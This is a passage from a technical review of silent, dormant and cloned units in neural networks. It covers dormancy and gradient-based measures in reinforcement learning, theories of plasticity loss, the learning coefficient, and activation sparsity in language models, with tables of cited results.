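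Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2024) reuse the idea in a different form in *Neuroplastic Expansion in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They start with a network at about 20% of its final size, add the connections with the largest gradients, and prune only units that are fully dormant (τ = 0). This strict threshold lowers the risk of deleting a useful but rarely active unit, though such a unit can still score zero on a small sample. The pruned connections can return in a later round of growth.

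Agents with fewer dormant units do not always perform better. *Reward Inflation* (2026) varied the rate at which rewards grow during training, and a rate of 10% left the fewest dormant units but gave the worst performance. *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) encouraged a network's internal representation to spread evenly in all directions, which reduced dormancy and improved performance on ten Atari games. An intervention can affect dormancy and learning through separate mechanisms, so neither result is strong evidence about the effect of dormancy itself.

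### Saturated tanh units

The τ score is based on how close a unit's output is to zero, which suits ReLU but not every activation function. Tanh flattens out at −1 and 1, so a tanh unit with a very large pre-activation on every input always outputs about 1. Its gradients are close to zero, but it has one of the highest τ scores in its layer.

Kooi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Hadamard Representation*, therefore used a different test. They estimated the distribution of each unit's outputs over a batch and counted the unit as dormant if the distribution had a sharp peak, as it does when a tanh unit is stuck near −1 or 1. In DQN agents trained on eight Atari games, about 40% of tanh units were dormant by this test, compared with about 60% of ReLU units. The tanh networks also had a higher effective rank, a measure of how many independent directions a layer's outputs use, but they played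 worse than the ReLU networks.

Kooi and colleagues attribute this to the constant output of a stuck tanh unit. If the unit always outputs 1 and has an outgoing weight of 0.7, it adds 0.7 to the next unit's pre-activation on every input, as a bias would, whereas a dead ReLU unit adds nothing. In the game Seaquest, the dormant tanh units' contribution to the value estimates grew to be comparable to that of the live units. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, since the next layer's bias could in principle cancel a constant, and tanh may do worse than ReLU for unrelated reasons.

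The two kinds of unit affect the learning coefficient more similarly than their effects on the output suggest. Raising a stuck tanh unit's outgoing weight by 0.1 and lowering the next unit's bias by 0.1 leaves the output almost unchanged, because the outgoing weight duplicates an existing bias. The incoming weights also barely matter while the unit stays stuck. At the finite tolerance of a sampling estimate, such a unit would therefore add almost nothing to the estimated coefficient. However, these directions in parameter space are only nearly flat, because tanh is analytic.

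Kooi and colleagues propose replacing a layer with the product of two tanh layers, so that an output is constant only if both factors are. If each factor is constant with probability 0.39, independently of the other, about 15% (0.39²) of the products should be dormant, but they measured 30%. With ReLU, a zero in either factor makes the product zero. Assuming independence again, about 86% should be dormant, but they measured 73%. Both changes are in the expected direction but much smaller than expected, so the two factors probably tend to go dormant together. The product layer raised DQN's score by 13%.

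The same study found hardly any dormant units in two recent continuous-control agents, SimbaV2 and MR.Q, which have layer normalisation built in. So high dormancy is common in older Atari agents but is not inherent to reinforcement learning.

### Measuring gradients instead

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* that a unit's ability to learn matters more than its current output. They give three reasons why activation scores fail in complex networks. Where several branches merge before the activation function, the merged output does not show what the units in each branch contributed. With activation functions other than ReLU, an output near zero need not mean that a unit is inactive. Normalisation rescales a whole layer's values together, so a unit's measured activation depends less directly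 on its own weights.

Their replacement, GraMa, has the same form as the dormancy score but uses gradients:

Gᵢ = average of |∂L/∂hᵢ| / [(1/H)·Σₖ average of |∂L/∂hₖ|],

where L is the loss on an input. A unit is inactive if Gᵢ ≤ τ. Their method ReGraMa then recycles inactive units just as ReDo does.

They prove that a dead ReLU unit also has a gradient score of zero, so the two measures should agree on dead units in simple networks. The proof uses the gradient with respect to the unit's incoming weights, which is zero for a dead unit because it passes back through the ReLU. The formula as written uses the derivative with respect to the unit's output, which is g(x)·q in the notation used earlier and need not be zero for a dead unit. A score based on incoming weights is also zero for a freshly recycled unit until its outgoing weights have moved, but checking only every 1,000 steps gives them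 time to move.

In a simple ReLU network that learned new image classes one after another, the two recycling methods brought similar improvements. The methods differed in BRO-net, a control agent with layer normalisation and residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. On a task in which a simulated dog learns to walk, ReDo recycled many units that had large gradients and missed many that had small ones. Liu and colleagues also followed 1,000 units whose gradient scores were below 0.0095 early in training, and none of those scores later rose above that value.

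The table gives performance relative to an unmodified BRO-net, averaged over three runs. Continual Backprop is an older method that recycles units based on their estimated usefulness.

| Task | ReGraMa | ReDo | Continual Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid stand | 1.21 | 1.17 | 1.18 |
| Humanoid run | 1.16 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Dog stand | 1.12 | 0.92 | 1.06 |
| Dog walk | 1.08 | 0.94 | 1.09 |

ReDo made the agent slightly worse on three of the four tasks, while ReGraMa improved it on all four. ReGraMa's advantage over Continual Backprop is smaller, and it has no advantage on the last task. With three runs and standard deviations of up to 0.12, several of the differences are within the noise. ReGraMa also resets parameters of the normalisation layers, and Liu and colleagues report that this improves performance. Some of its advantage may therefore come from those resets rather than from a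 better choice of which hidden units to reset.

### Teams of agents

Two studies from 2026 compare activation and gradient measures in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn to cooperate. In *PRIME*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2026) simulated three drones that provide emergency phone coverage for 20 people. The drones shared one network with two hidden layers of 32 units, and the task changed eight times during training.

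Without resets, about 45% of the units in the first layer of the drones' policy network were dormant at a typical point in training, but only 17% received almost no gradient. At least 62% of the dormant units were therefore still receiving gradients, even if every unit in that 17% was dormant. This lower limit ranged from 50% to 90% during training. In one layer of the value network, the share of dormant units and the share of units receiving almost no gradient were the same, at about 62%.

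PRIME resets a unit only if both its activation and its gradient are low. Qiu and colleagues compared it with resets based on activation alone and with no resets.

| Method | Return, changing task | Return, fixed task |
|---|---|---|
| No resets | 58.1 | 83.4 |
| Resets based on activation alone | 39.4 | 50.6 |
| PRIME | 72.6 | 78.4 |

PRIME also cut the share of dormant neurons from 40–45% to 10–20% when the task changed. On a fixed task, the network performed best without intervention, even though 40–45% of its neurons were dormant.

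The poor result for activation-based resets depends heavily on the threshold. Qiu and colleagues set τ to 0.5, so a unit counted as dormant if it was at most half as active as the average, whereas ReDo used at most 0.1 on Atari. At τ = 0.05, resets based on activation alone achieved a return of about 69, well above the result without resets. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from resetting moderately active units. The study used only two random seeds, and PRIME's result was sensitive to timing. With purely periodic resets, resetting every 200 updates gave a return of 75.3, but resetting every 211 gave 55.8, below the result without resets.

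The significance of a low gradient also depends on the size of the weights. In *Stagnant Neuron*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) divide the length of a unit's gradient by the length of its incoming weight vector, average this ratio over time, and compare it with the layer's average. They call a unit stagnant if the result is below 0.25. If two units have gradients of length 0.1 but weight vectors of lengths 1 and 10, GraMa-style scores might treat them alike. The relative measure is ten times lower for the second unit, whose weights would take much longer to change direction.

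They trained teams on battles in the video game StarCraft II. Stagnant units were mainly in the mixing network, which combines the agents' separate value estimates into one for the team, and most of them stayed stagnant from one check to the next. Their number changed over time in a different way from the numbers of dormant and GraMa-inactive units, and neither ReDo nor ReGraMa dealt with them well. Refreshing the target network every 10 steps led to many more stagnant units than refreshing it every 50, and refreshing it every 200 led to the fewest, which fits the earlier evidence that moving targets damage networks.

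However, a unit can be stagnant without being degenerate. It can fire often and strongly affect the output, in which case changing its weights would raise the loss and the unit adds its full share to the learning coefficient. At a minimum of the loss, the average gradient is zero for every unit, live or dead. Measures based on average gradients can help decide which units to reset during training, but finding the units that create flat directions still requires recording their activations, ideally over far more than 64 states.

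## Whether silent units cause lost plasticity

Silent units can reduce a network's plasticity, its ability to fit new data or new targets with further training. Plasticity can also be lost for other reasons, and removing silent units does not always restore it. A low learning coefficient λ is a weaker sign of lost plasticity than silent units are, because λ describes the loss the network has already minimised, while plasticity depends on the gradients of the loss it is trained on next.

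### What a network loses

Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define loss of plasticity by comparing two runs on the newest task. One starts from the weights that earlier tasks left behind and the other from fresh random weights, and both use the same optimiser. The loss of plasticity is

(final loss from the old weights) − (final loss from fresh weights).

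If the experienced network ends at 0.5 and the fresh one at 0.1, the difference is 0.4. A negative difference means the earlier training helped.

Forgetting is a decline in performance on old tasks. Forgetting and lost plasticity can each occur without the other. For example, a network that still performs its first task perfectly but cannot learn its fiftieth has lost plasticity without forgetting anything.

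Researchers also distinguish trainability, which is how well the network can fit the new training data, from generalisability, which is how well it then does on unseen data. A network can lose generalisability while remaining trainable. The argument about silent units mostly concerns trainability.

### Why a silent unit might matter

The factor that sets a dead unit's gradients to zero, 1[w·x + b > 0], depends on the inputs and the unit's own weights, but not on the targets. If a new task keeps the same images and changes only their labels, a unit in the first hidden layer that was dead on the old task is still dead on the new one, and plain gradient descent cannot reactivate it, however large the errors are. A network in which 90 of the 100 hidden units have died this way has to learn the new task with the remaining ten, while a freshly initialized network of the same size has 100.

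That is hard to dispute, but it shows that silence causes lost plasticity only when the new task requires the missing units. Sokar and colleagues' Atari agents played just as well without their dormant units, so they evidently had more units than they needed. The argument is also weaker for units that are dormant but not dead, because they still receive some gradient.

### Surfaces that trap gradient descent

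In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) try to explain why a network that has lost plasticity does not recover on its own. They study traps, which are surfaces in weight space where the gradient of the loss points along the surface. Training that follows the gradient continuously cannot leave such a surface. Training in finite steps might leave a curved surface but stays on a flat one, and both kinds of trap they identify are flat. They focus mainly on traps that exist regardless of the data, since those would persist from one task to the next.

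Frozen units produce one kind of trap. If a unit's activation function has zero slope on every input the network receives, the unit's incoming weights get no gradient and stay fixed. This covers dead ReLU units and, approximately, tanh units stuck near −1 or 1. The theorem assumes that the unit stays frozen, which limits how well it applies to later layers, where changes in the layers below can revive a unit. The trap fixes only the frozen units' incoming weights and leaves all the others free.

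Cloned units can also limit what a network learns, even though, unlike dead units, they fire and receive gradients. If two hidden units have the same incoming weights and bias, and each has an outgoing weight of 0.5, they produce the same output on every input and pass back the same errors. Their gradients are therefore identical, and no new data will separate them. A network made of 50 such pairs can only learn what a network of 50 units could learn.

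Joudaki and colleagues prove this under a looser condition than identical weights. They divide the units into blocks and require only that certain sums agree. For any two blocks, each unit in the first must send the same total weight to the second, and each unit in the second must receive the same total weight from the first. For example, the weights between two blocks of two units might be

| | To unit C | To unit D |
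|---|---|---|
| From unit A | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| From unit B | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Every row and column adds up to 1, so if A and B have equal outputs, C and D receive the same input, as they would if all four weights were 0.5. All four weights also get the same gradient, so each step changes them by the same amount and the sums stay equal.

### Escaping from the traps

To test the theorem on clones, Joudaki and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs, doubled their width by copying every unit, and trained them for another 500 epochs. They measured how much of the variation in the clones' activations each block's average explained. In a fully connected network trained with stochastic gradient descent, the clones did not diverge, and the enlarged network followed the same course as the original. The clones did not diverge under Adam either.

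Small disturbances let networks escape the trap formed by cloned units. In the fully connected networks, adding noise of relative size 0.01 in a single step was enough to start the escape. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also worked because it sometimes switches off one clone but not the other. A vision transformer escaped too but did not move far from the trap. Normalisation layers alone did not separate clones that were already perfect.

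These escape experiments all used cloned units, and there are good reasons not to extend their results to dead ones. Two clones need only a tiny difference between them, which the gradient can then enlarge. If a dead unit's highest pre-activation on any input is −1, something other than the gradient must raise it all the way to zero. Dropout in the unit's own layer has no effect because its output is already zero, though dropout in an earlier layer might occasionally make it fire. Noise that reaches a dead unit's weights can revive it, but one small step would rarely be enough.

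### Does success on one task create the trap?

Joudaki and colleagues argue that the same changes that help a network on its current task push it towards these traps. They start with the correlations between a layer's units before the activation function, and measure diversity by the effective rank. For M units, this is M² divided by the sum of the squared correlations, including each unit's correlation of 1 with itself. Two units with a correlation of 0.5 have an effective rank of 4/2.5 = 1.6.

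For normally distributed pre-activations, they prove that a nonlinear activation raises this rank by at least the factor

1 + γ·Ψ/S.

S is the sum of the squared correlations, and Ψ is the sum of r²(1 − r²) over all the correlations r between different units. γ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the activation function. For a ReLU, it increases as the bias becomes more negative. A unit that fires on half its inputs has γ ≈ 0.15, but one with a bias of −2, which fires on 2.3% of them, has γ ≈ 0.83. In the example with two units, the guaranteed rank after the activation is about 1.64 when γ ≈ 0.15 and 1.80 when γ ≈ 0.83. They infer from this that pressure for diverse features drives ReLU units towards silence.

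The other factor, Ψ, is zero only if every correlation is 0, 1 or −1. Late in training, a classifier's features often become low-rank, with examples of the same class nearly coinciding. If the rank has stopped changing, the formula implies that each pair of units is either uncorrelated or perfectly correlated, and perfectly correlated units look like clones.

The claim that compression for one task hinders the next therefore rests mainly on clones, because this account attributes dead units to the opposite pressure, towards more diversity. The theorem describes how an activation function changes given correlations. It does not show that gradient descent tends towards a high γ, so the link between diversity and dying units remains a conjecture with some supporting evidence.

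Joudaki and colleagues trained four types of network on 40 tasks in a row, with 500 steps per task. Each task used five classes from the Tiny ImageNet photo collection. Dead or duplicate units became more common as training accuracy fell, and the mix of the two depended on the architecture. Normalisation reduced both kinds of unit and generally kept accuracy higher.

The measurements are looser than the theorems. A unit counted as dead if its output was practically zero on more than 95% of the samples, so a unit that fired on 4% of them would count, although it still receives a gradient. Two units counted as duplicates if their activations had a cosine similarity above 0.95, but the theorem also requires clones to have matching outgoing weights, which this measure doesn't include. Many of the counted units may therefore have been near a trap but not in one.

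In another experiment, a network was trained on a slowly drifting regression target for 5 million examples. Its errors grew and its rank fell under ordinary training, but both trends reversed when Joudaki and colleagues switched to Continual Backprop halfway through. This is good evidence that fresh units restore plasticity. It is weaker evidence that silent units caused the loss, because Continual Backprop also replaces units that fire often but contribute little.

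### Losing plasticity without silent units

Klein and colleagues conclude from their survey that it is unclear whether dormant units cause the loss of plasticity or merely accompany it. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2025) go further in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*. They find several independent mechanisms and report that no single remedy prevents the loss in every case. Layer normalisation combined with weight decay worked well on both artificial tasks and Atari games. Layer normalisation also helps to revive dead units, so its success is compatible with silent units being one of the mechanisms.

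A rival explanation for lost plasticity is that units become linear rather than silent. Klein and colleagues describe experiments in which a change of task pushed a unit's pre-activations up or down on all the training examples. The unit is dead if they all end up negative, but if they all end up positive, it is always active and has become linear. A linear unit receives full gradients and no dormancy score would flag it, but it can't add nonlinearity to the network's output until its pre-activations are negative on some of the data again.

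A second rival explanation applies even to networks with no activation function, which cannot contain dead units. Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand (2026), in *SingularClip*, study how evenly a weight matrix transmits signals. A matrix stretches some directions more than others, by factors called its singular values, and backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the same factors. If earlier tasks have left one direction with a factor of 1 and another with 0.001, and a new task depends on the second, the layers below receive a gradient a thousand times weaker than if it depended on the first.

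For a two-layer linear network, the time needed to learn a task that requires the weakest directions has a proven lower bound that grows with the logarithm of the condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. The slowdown resembles the case of q·w·x near q = w = 0, where each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so both grow slowly at first when they are tiny.

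Kastner and colleagues also tested this directly by giving ReLU networks uneven weights before any training. They set a chosen number of singular values to 1 and the rest to about 0.00001, then rescaled the matrices to keep their overall size the same. Networks with fewer large singular values took longer to fit a set of handwritten digits. These networks had no earlier tasks, so a buildup of dormant units cannot explain the delay. The uneven weights could themselves have silenced some units, but together with the linear theorem, the test makes a good case for a separate cause.

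### Lost curvature

The curvature of the loss may offer a single description of several of these mechanisms. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues (2025) examined the Hessian at the start of each new task. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues give the curvature in different directions. In a sequence of image classification tasks, the network still had many directions with clearly positive curvature at task 50, but by task 300 nearly all the eigenvalues had collapsed towards zero. They report that this collapse precedes the failure to learn, so it is not just a result of that failure.

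To see why it would matter, they analyse a simplified ReLU network in which each unit's pattern of firing stays fixed and only the first layer learns. With squared error, the errors split into independent components. At each step, gradient descent with step size η multiplies a component by 1 − ημ, where μ is an eigenvalue of a matrix built from the network's gradients on the training examples. After 1,000 steps, almost nothing is left of a component with ημ = 0.01, while 99% is left of one with ημ = 0.00001. A task is learnable within the available steps only if most of its initial error lies in components that shrink quickly.

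This matrix is a sum with one term per unit, and a dead unit's term is zero. A cloned unit's term has the same form as its twin's, so it adds no new component. Dead and cloned units can therefore both cause the collapse, and Prakash and colleagues argue that remedies aimed at different symptoms all work by preventing it. Their own remedy combines weight decay with a penalty that keeps the rank of the features high.

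Silent units are therefore one of several ways a network can lose curvature. We can't tell from the eigenvalues alone how much of the collapse in a given network comes from silent units, because dead units and duplicate units produce much the same eigenvalues. Deleting the dead units' weights from the Hessian and counting the near-zero eigenvalues that remain would distinguish the two causes.

### When the task changes gradually

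The standard tests of plasticity switch abruptly from one task to the next. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, asked how much of the loss of plasticity comes from this abruptness. In one experiment, a network had to memorise random labels for 5,120 handwritten digits, with new labels for every task. After 50 abrupt changes, its training accuracy had fallen from 100% to chance. When they instead faded the old labels into complete uncertainty and then faded in the new ones, in steps of 2%, the network kept nearly perfect accuracy.

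Smaller steps also left fewer dormant units, defined here as units that fired on fewer than 1% of the test inputs. This would be expected if dormancy caused lost plasticity, or if abrupt changes caused the two separately. Smaller steps had other effects too, including keeping the largest curvature of the loss lower. The experiment therefore supports abruptness as a cause of lost plasticity, but it doesn't show whether abrupt changes do this by silencing units.

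Liu and Mou also prove that gradient descent can follow a slowly moving minimum, assuming that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. A ReLU network does not satisfy this assumption even when all its units are live, because the rescaling symmetry creates flat directions. The theorem therefore doesn't establish what happens around dead units, where there are many more flat directions.

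In a comparison with the gradual schedule, ReDo gave moderate protection against plasticity loss on images. On two artificial text tasks with a small transformer, ReDo failed, while gradually mixing examples from the new task into the old one worked. The text result is hard to interpret as evidence about dormancy. If the transformer had few dormant units, it lost plasticity without them, but if it had many, ReDo may have failed to reactivate them.

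### Removing dormancy and measuring what returns

The most direct evidence comes from *Load Balancing Neurons* (Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling, 2026), which reports dormancy and accuracy for many methods on the same tasks. In its first benchmark, a ResNet-18 learned to classify 100 kinds of image, starting with five and adding five more at a time. The paper compares each method with networks trained from scratch at every stage, so the last column below is close to the definition of lost plasticity, except that it uses test accuracy. Units count as dormant if their score is below 0.01.

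| Method | Dormant units at the end | Accuracy | Difference from fresh networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load balancing | at most 5% | 78.0% | +1.36 |
| Pull towards the initial weights | at most 5% | 76.9% | +0.22 |
| Continual Backprop | at most 5% | 76.7% | +0.05 |
| Shrinking the weights and adding noise | 19.5% | 75.5% | −1.12 |
| Ordinary training | 50.0% | 74.4% | −2.24 |
| ReDo | 62.3% | 72.7% | −3.95 |

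Among the methods that left many units dormant, those with more dormant units had lower accuracy. The methods that kept dormancy near zero all did at least as well as fresh networks. Taken alone, the table rather favours the idea that silent units cause the loss of plasticity. ReDo is not a counterexample, because it failed to reduce dormancy here.

But dormancy cannot explain the differences among the top three methods. Load balancing adds an offset to each unit's pre-activation and adjusts the offset after every batch until the unit fires on about half of its inputs. It beats Continual Backprop by about 1.3 percentage points, although both methods leave few dormant units.

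Robine and colleagues found that networks with leaky ReLU, whose units always pass on some gradient, still ended 1.08 points below the fresh networks, and networks with GELU ended 0.72 points below. Networks can therefore lose plasticity without any units dying completely, though preventing such death may have helped, since the gap with ordinary ReLU was 2.24 points. The comparison is imperfect because the fresh networks used ReLU, and the three activation functions may differ in accuracy even without a loss of plasticity.

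The second benchmark is the clearest case of dormancy falling without a full recovery. A small convolutional network learned 2,000 tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of photograph apart. Accuracy ended at 79.0% with ordinary training and 88.8% with Continual Backprop. ReDo removed most of the units that never fired but reached only 81.7%, a gain about a quarter as large as Continual Backprop's.

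After ReDo, the main remaining problem was units that fired too often. Most fired on 75% to 95% of the inputs, which made them nearly linear. Continual Backprop had a similar problem early on, but after about 500 tasks its firing rates spread out and its accuracy improved. Units that fire too often are a plausible reason for ReDo's poor result, but they may not be the only one. The best version of ReDo recycled units every ten steps, and resets that frequent could themselves interfere with learning.

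Balanced firing doesn't fully explain plasticity either. The highest accuracy on this benchmark, 91.2%, came from a network with a form of layer normalisation, in which some units fired rarely and others almost always. When Robine and colleagues pushed all the units in that network towards a firing rate of 50%, accuracy fell by about half a point. A network can evidently learn well even when some of its units rarely fire.

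The same study casts doubt on weight growth as a general explanation for lost plasticity. Klein and colleagues list weight growth as a common feature of networks that have lost plasticity. But on the benchmark with 100 classes, ordinary training and ReDo ended with the smallest weights. Robine and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which keeps shrinking a silent unit's weights when no gradient opposes it. Dying units can therefore lower the average weight size, so a decrease is not necessarily a sign of health.

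### From a low λ to low plasticity

Dead units lower λ and also reduce what a network can learn next, so a low λ might be a warning sign of lost plasticity. Prakash and colleagues point to a connection of this kind. They say that singular learning theory explains why models move towards singular regions, and that their own work studies the consequences for continual learning.

If a network fits its old task perfectly under squared error and the new task has the same inputs, any direction that is flat for the old task is also flat for the new one, at least at the starting point. This is because a direction is flat for the old task only if moving along it leaves the output unchanged on every input, so the new loss doesn't change either, whatever the new targets are.

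The next question is whether a flat direction stays flat once training moves the other weights, which λ does not measure. The table uses the earlier network with ten inputs and one output, and assumes the new task keeps the same inputs. Both kinds of clone have the same incoming weights and bias as their twin.

| State of the unit | Added to λ | Gradient on the new task | What plain gradient descent can do |
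|---|---|---|---|
| Live, with its own boundary | 5.5 | Nonzero | Train it at once |
| Clone, with outgoing weights equal | about 3.3 | Same as its twin's | Train the pair as one unit |
| Clone, with outgoing weights unequal | about 3.3 | Different from its twin's | Separate the pair |
| Recycled | 0.5 | Nonzero for the outgoing weight | Train it fully after one step |
| Dead | 0 | Zero | Nothing |

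The dead unit adds nothing to λ or to the network's ability to learn the next task, so λ and plasticity match. Even here, they match only while the inputs stay the same, because new inputs may activate the unit and let it learn.

As the recycled unit shows, a unit can contribute little to λ and still have its full capacity to learn. Once training on the new task changes the recycled unit's outgoing weight, all its weights receive gradients. With 40 recycled units, the earlier network's λ is 200 lower than when all its units are live, yet training can put all 40 to use.

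Clones also break the link between λ and plasticity. Two units that share the same boundary and have outgoing weights of 0.5 and 0.5 contribute exactly as much to λ as two with 0.9 and 0.1, since weight can be transferred between the units in either pair without changing the output. On a new task, the units in the equal pair move together indefinitely. In the unequal pair, the incoming weights of one unit receive a gradient nine times as large as those of the other, so the boundaries soon separate. λ is therefore the same whether or not the pair is trapped. The equal pair also adds more to λ than a recycled unit does, although the recycled unit is more useful for new learning.

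A high λ does not guarantee plasticity either, because the exact λ counts a direction of curvature 0.000001 the same as one of curvature 1. A network might have all its units live, each with its own boundary, and still learn slowly because some of its weights have almost no influence on the output. Kastner and colleagues study this kind of unevenness, which λ does not measure.

The estimated LLC could be a better guide here, because directions of low curvature add little to it and gradient descent learns slowly along them. With a step size of 0.01, 10,000 steps would remove nearly all of the error along a direction of curvature 1, but only about 63% at a curvature of 0.01 and 1% at 0.0001. For squared error and unchanged inputs, the part of the Hessian that depends only on the network's first derivatives is the same for both tasks, so the comparison also applies to the new task. This argument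 follows from the formulas but still needs an experimental test.

Even then, the estimate does not show whether the new task's errors lie along the steep directions or the shallow ones. In classifiers, confident answers also lower the estimate, but if the labels then change, those answers are almost all wrong and the gradients at the output are close to their maximum.

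## Sparsity that a network learns because it is useful

Some inactivity helps a network, and it does not always flatten the loss. A unit may fire only for a rare feature, but it is still live and its weights affect the loss. The task may need fewer units than the network has, which leaves whole units unused. Training may also drive individual weights to zero, so that only a few connections contribute to the output. The table compares these cases for a ReLU unit with ten inputs and one output.

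| Case | What the network gains | Added to λ |
|---|---|---|
| Unit that fires only for a rare feature | Correct answers on rare inputs, with no effect on the rest | 5.5, as for other live units |
| Unused unit, dead by a clear margin | The same accuracy with fewer weights to set precisely | 0 |
| Live unit with seven incoming weights at zero | No interference from seven irrelevant inputs | 5.5 if the zeros can change, 2 if they are fixed |

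### A detector for one input in 10,000

Suppose a unit in a classifier fires on one input in 10,000. On those inputs, the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 with the unit and 0.001 without it. Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, so removing the unit raises the loss on those inputs from 0.1 to 6.9. The average loss rises by only 0.0007, which would be hard to notice on a loss curve, even though the network fails on almost all of those inputs.

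Whether such a unit is worth having depends on the amount of data. By the free energy formula, a Bayesian learner prefers the network with the unit once n times the rise in average loss from lacking it exceeds 5.5·log n. This happens at about 92,000 samples, when the feature has appeared about nine times. In a layer between two 512-unit layers, the unit adds 512 to λ, and the threshold rises to about 12 million samples, or 1,200 appearances. The unit barely changes the sampling estimator's result in either case.

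*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes units in language models that respond to French text, to patent documents, or to the word "return" only in the programming language Go. Setting one French unit to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The larger model has about 524,000 hidden units and the smaller one 12,000, so other units in the larger model probably respond to French too. A small effect from removing one unit therefore doesn't show that the feature it detects is unimportant.

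Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, looked for units that matter for rare tokens (words or pieces of words). In the last layer of several GPT-2 and Pythia models, they replaced one unit's activation at a time with its average and measured how much the loss on rare tokens changed. About 1% of the units had far more influence than the trend among the others would predict, and no such group appeared for common tokens. But they averaged the absolute change in loss, which counts increases and decreases alike. Units that influence rare tokens also don't necessarily fire rarely.

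### Few active units per token

Each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward block, a hidden layer that processes each token separately. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) measured the share of units in these blocks that fire on a given token. In T5-Base, a language model with ReLU units, this share fell from about 50% at the start of training to an average of 2.7% at the end.

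Few of those units were close to dead. In the first layer, 99% of them fired on more than 1% of 409,600 token positions, and the least active unit fired on about four positions. A layer can have few active units for any one token because different tokens activate different units.

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) reports many more silent units in OPT, a family of ReLU language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the units did not fire on any of the more than 20 million tokens tested. These layers were all in the first half of the network, and the second half had hardly any silent units.

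Voita and colleagues counted 5,351 token detectors among the live units of the 66-billion-parameter model. Each responds to one to five tokens, usually variants of one word, such as "school" and "Schools". It fires at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appears, and those tokens account for at least 95% of its activity. These detectors resemble the rare-feature unit described above.

The dead units are harder to classify. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers encode simple patterns and have more units than there are such patterns, so some units would be left over. They also acknowledge that a "dead" unit may respond to something too rare to appear in their data.

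### Sparse firing without a useful pattern

Li and colleagues also tested whether sparse firing reflects structure in the data. They trained an image transformer on random labels, and separately on images of random pixels. In both cases fewer than 10% of the units in every layer were active on a typical input. They also trained on an endless supply of random images and labels, which the network could not memorise. Some middle layers then had 10% to 20% of their units active, still far below the initial 50%.

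They trace this to the first steps of training. Let aⱼ be the activation of unit j, vⱼ its outgoing weights and y the target. For half the squared error, the derivative of the loss with respect to aᵢ is

vᵢ·(Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ − y).

At the start of training, the outgoing weights are random with mean zero, and are independent of one another and of the target. Every term therefore averages to zero except aᵢ‖vᵢ‖², which is positive for an active unit, so a gradient step tends to lower the activations of active units, whatever the data. In effect, random outgoing weights add noise to the output, and lower activations reduce that noise. The argument stops applying once training has fitted the outgoing weights to the targets.

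Sparse firing can still be useful when it arises this way. Li and colleagues kept only the 128 largest of the 3,072 activations in each block of an image transformer. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 74.83%, compared with 74.85% for the ordinary network. When they replaced 80% of the training labels with random ones, the restricted network reached 30.8% accuracy and the ordinary one 25.4%.

### Current architectures

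Many newer language models use gated units instead of ReLU. The most common design is SwiGLU, which *Prox* (2026) lists in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. A gated unit multiplies two functions of the input, so it adds

q·(u·x)·SiLU(g·x)

to the next layer, where u and g are two sets of incoming weights and SiLU is another name for Swish. SiLU is smooth, so a SwiGLU unit has no dead region.

Such models still concentrate their activity in a few units. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, set the smallest activations to zero on each input and measured the largest share they could drop while keeping 99% of the model's performance. In the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, this share was generally higher for larger models. It also depended on the task. In LLaDA-8B, which generates text by repeatedly refining a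 whole passage, it ranged from 51% to 83% across benchmarks. The dropped units change from input to input, so these figures don't measure how many units are always silent.

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted units that stay inactive across whole datasets in the first, middle and last layers of several models. For activation functions other than ReLU, they counted a unit as dead if its activation always stayed between −0.1 and 0.1. In the first layer, the share of dead units was about 23% in OPT-6.7B and 21% in Phi-2, which uses GELU, but at most 0.05% in the gated models Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen 2.5. The middle and last layers had almost none. In a gated unit, though, the activation function supplies only one of the two factors that are multiplied together, so a unit not counted as dead could still contribute nothing because its other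 weights are close to zero.

Unused gated units make the loss very flat. *Dead Directions* (2026) shows that if u, g and q all shrink to a small number t along one dimension, the output shrinks to about t³x²/2. At t = 0.1 and x = 1, the output is 0.0005, which raises the squared error from zero to 0.00000025. With one input and one output, K is proportional to q²u²g² near zero, so the exact contribution to λ is 1/2, but a sampling estimate would be close to zero.

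Exact zeros still occur in recent language models. Nemotron-H, an 8-billion-parameter language model, uses squared ReLU, and Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *BitSparse* that 92.7% of its feed-forward activations were zero. They also found that the share of zeros in a GPT-style model with 162 million parameters rose from about 50% to 82% during training, without any penalty on activity. *Training nGPT* (2026) also uses squared ReLU, following the newer Nemotron-3 design, and reports that SwiGLU lowered the training loss by up to 1% compared with squared ReLU but ran up to 5% slower.

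A high share of zero activations can come partly from unused units. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports 94.8% zero activations in a ReLU language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Many of the model's units had incoming weights less than a thousandth of the average size, so those units were effectively absent.

### Reviving unused units

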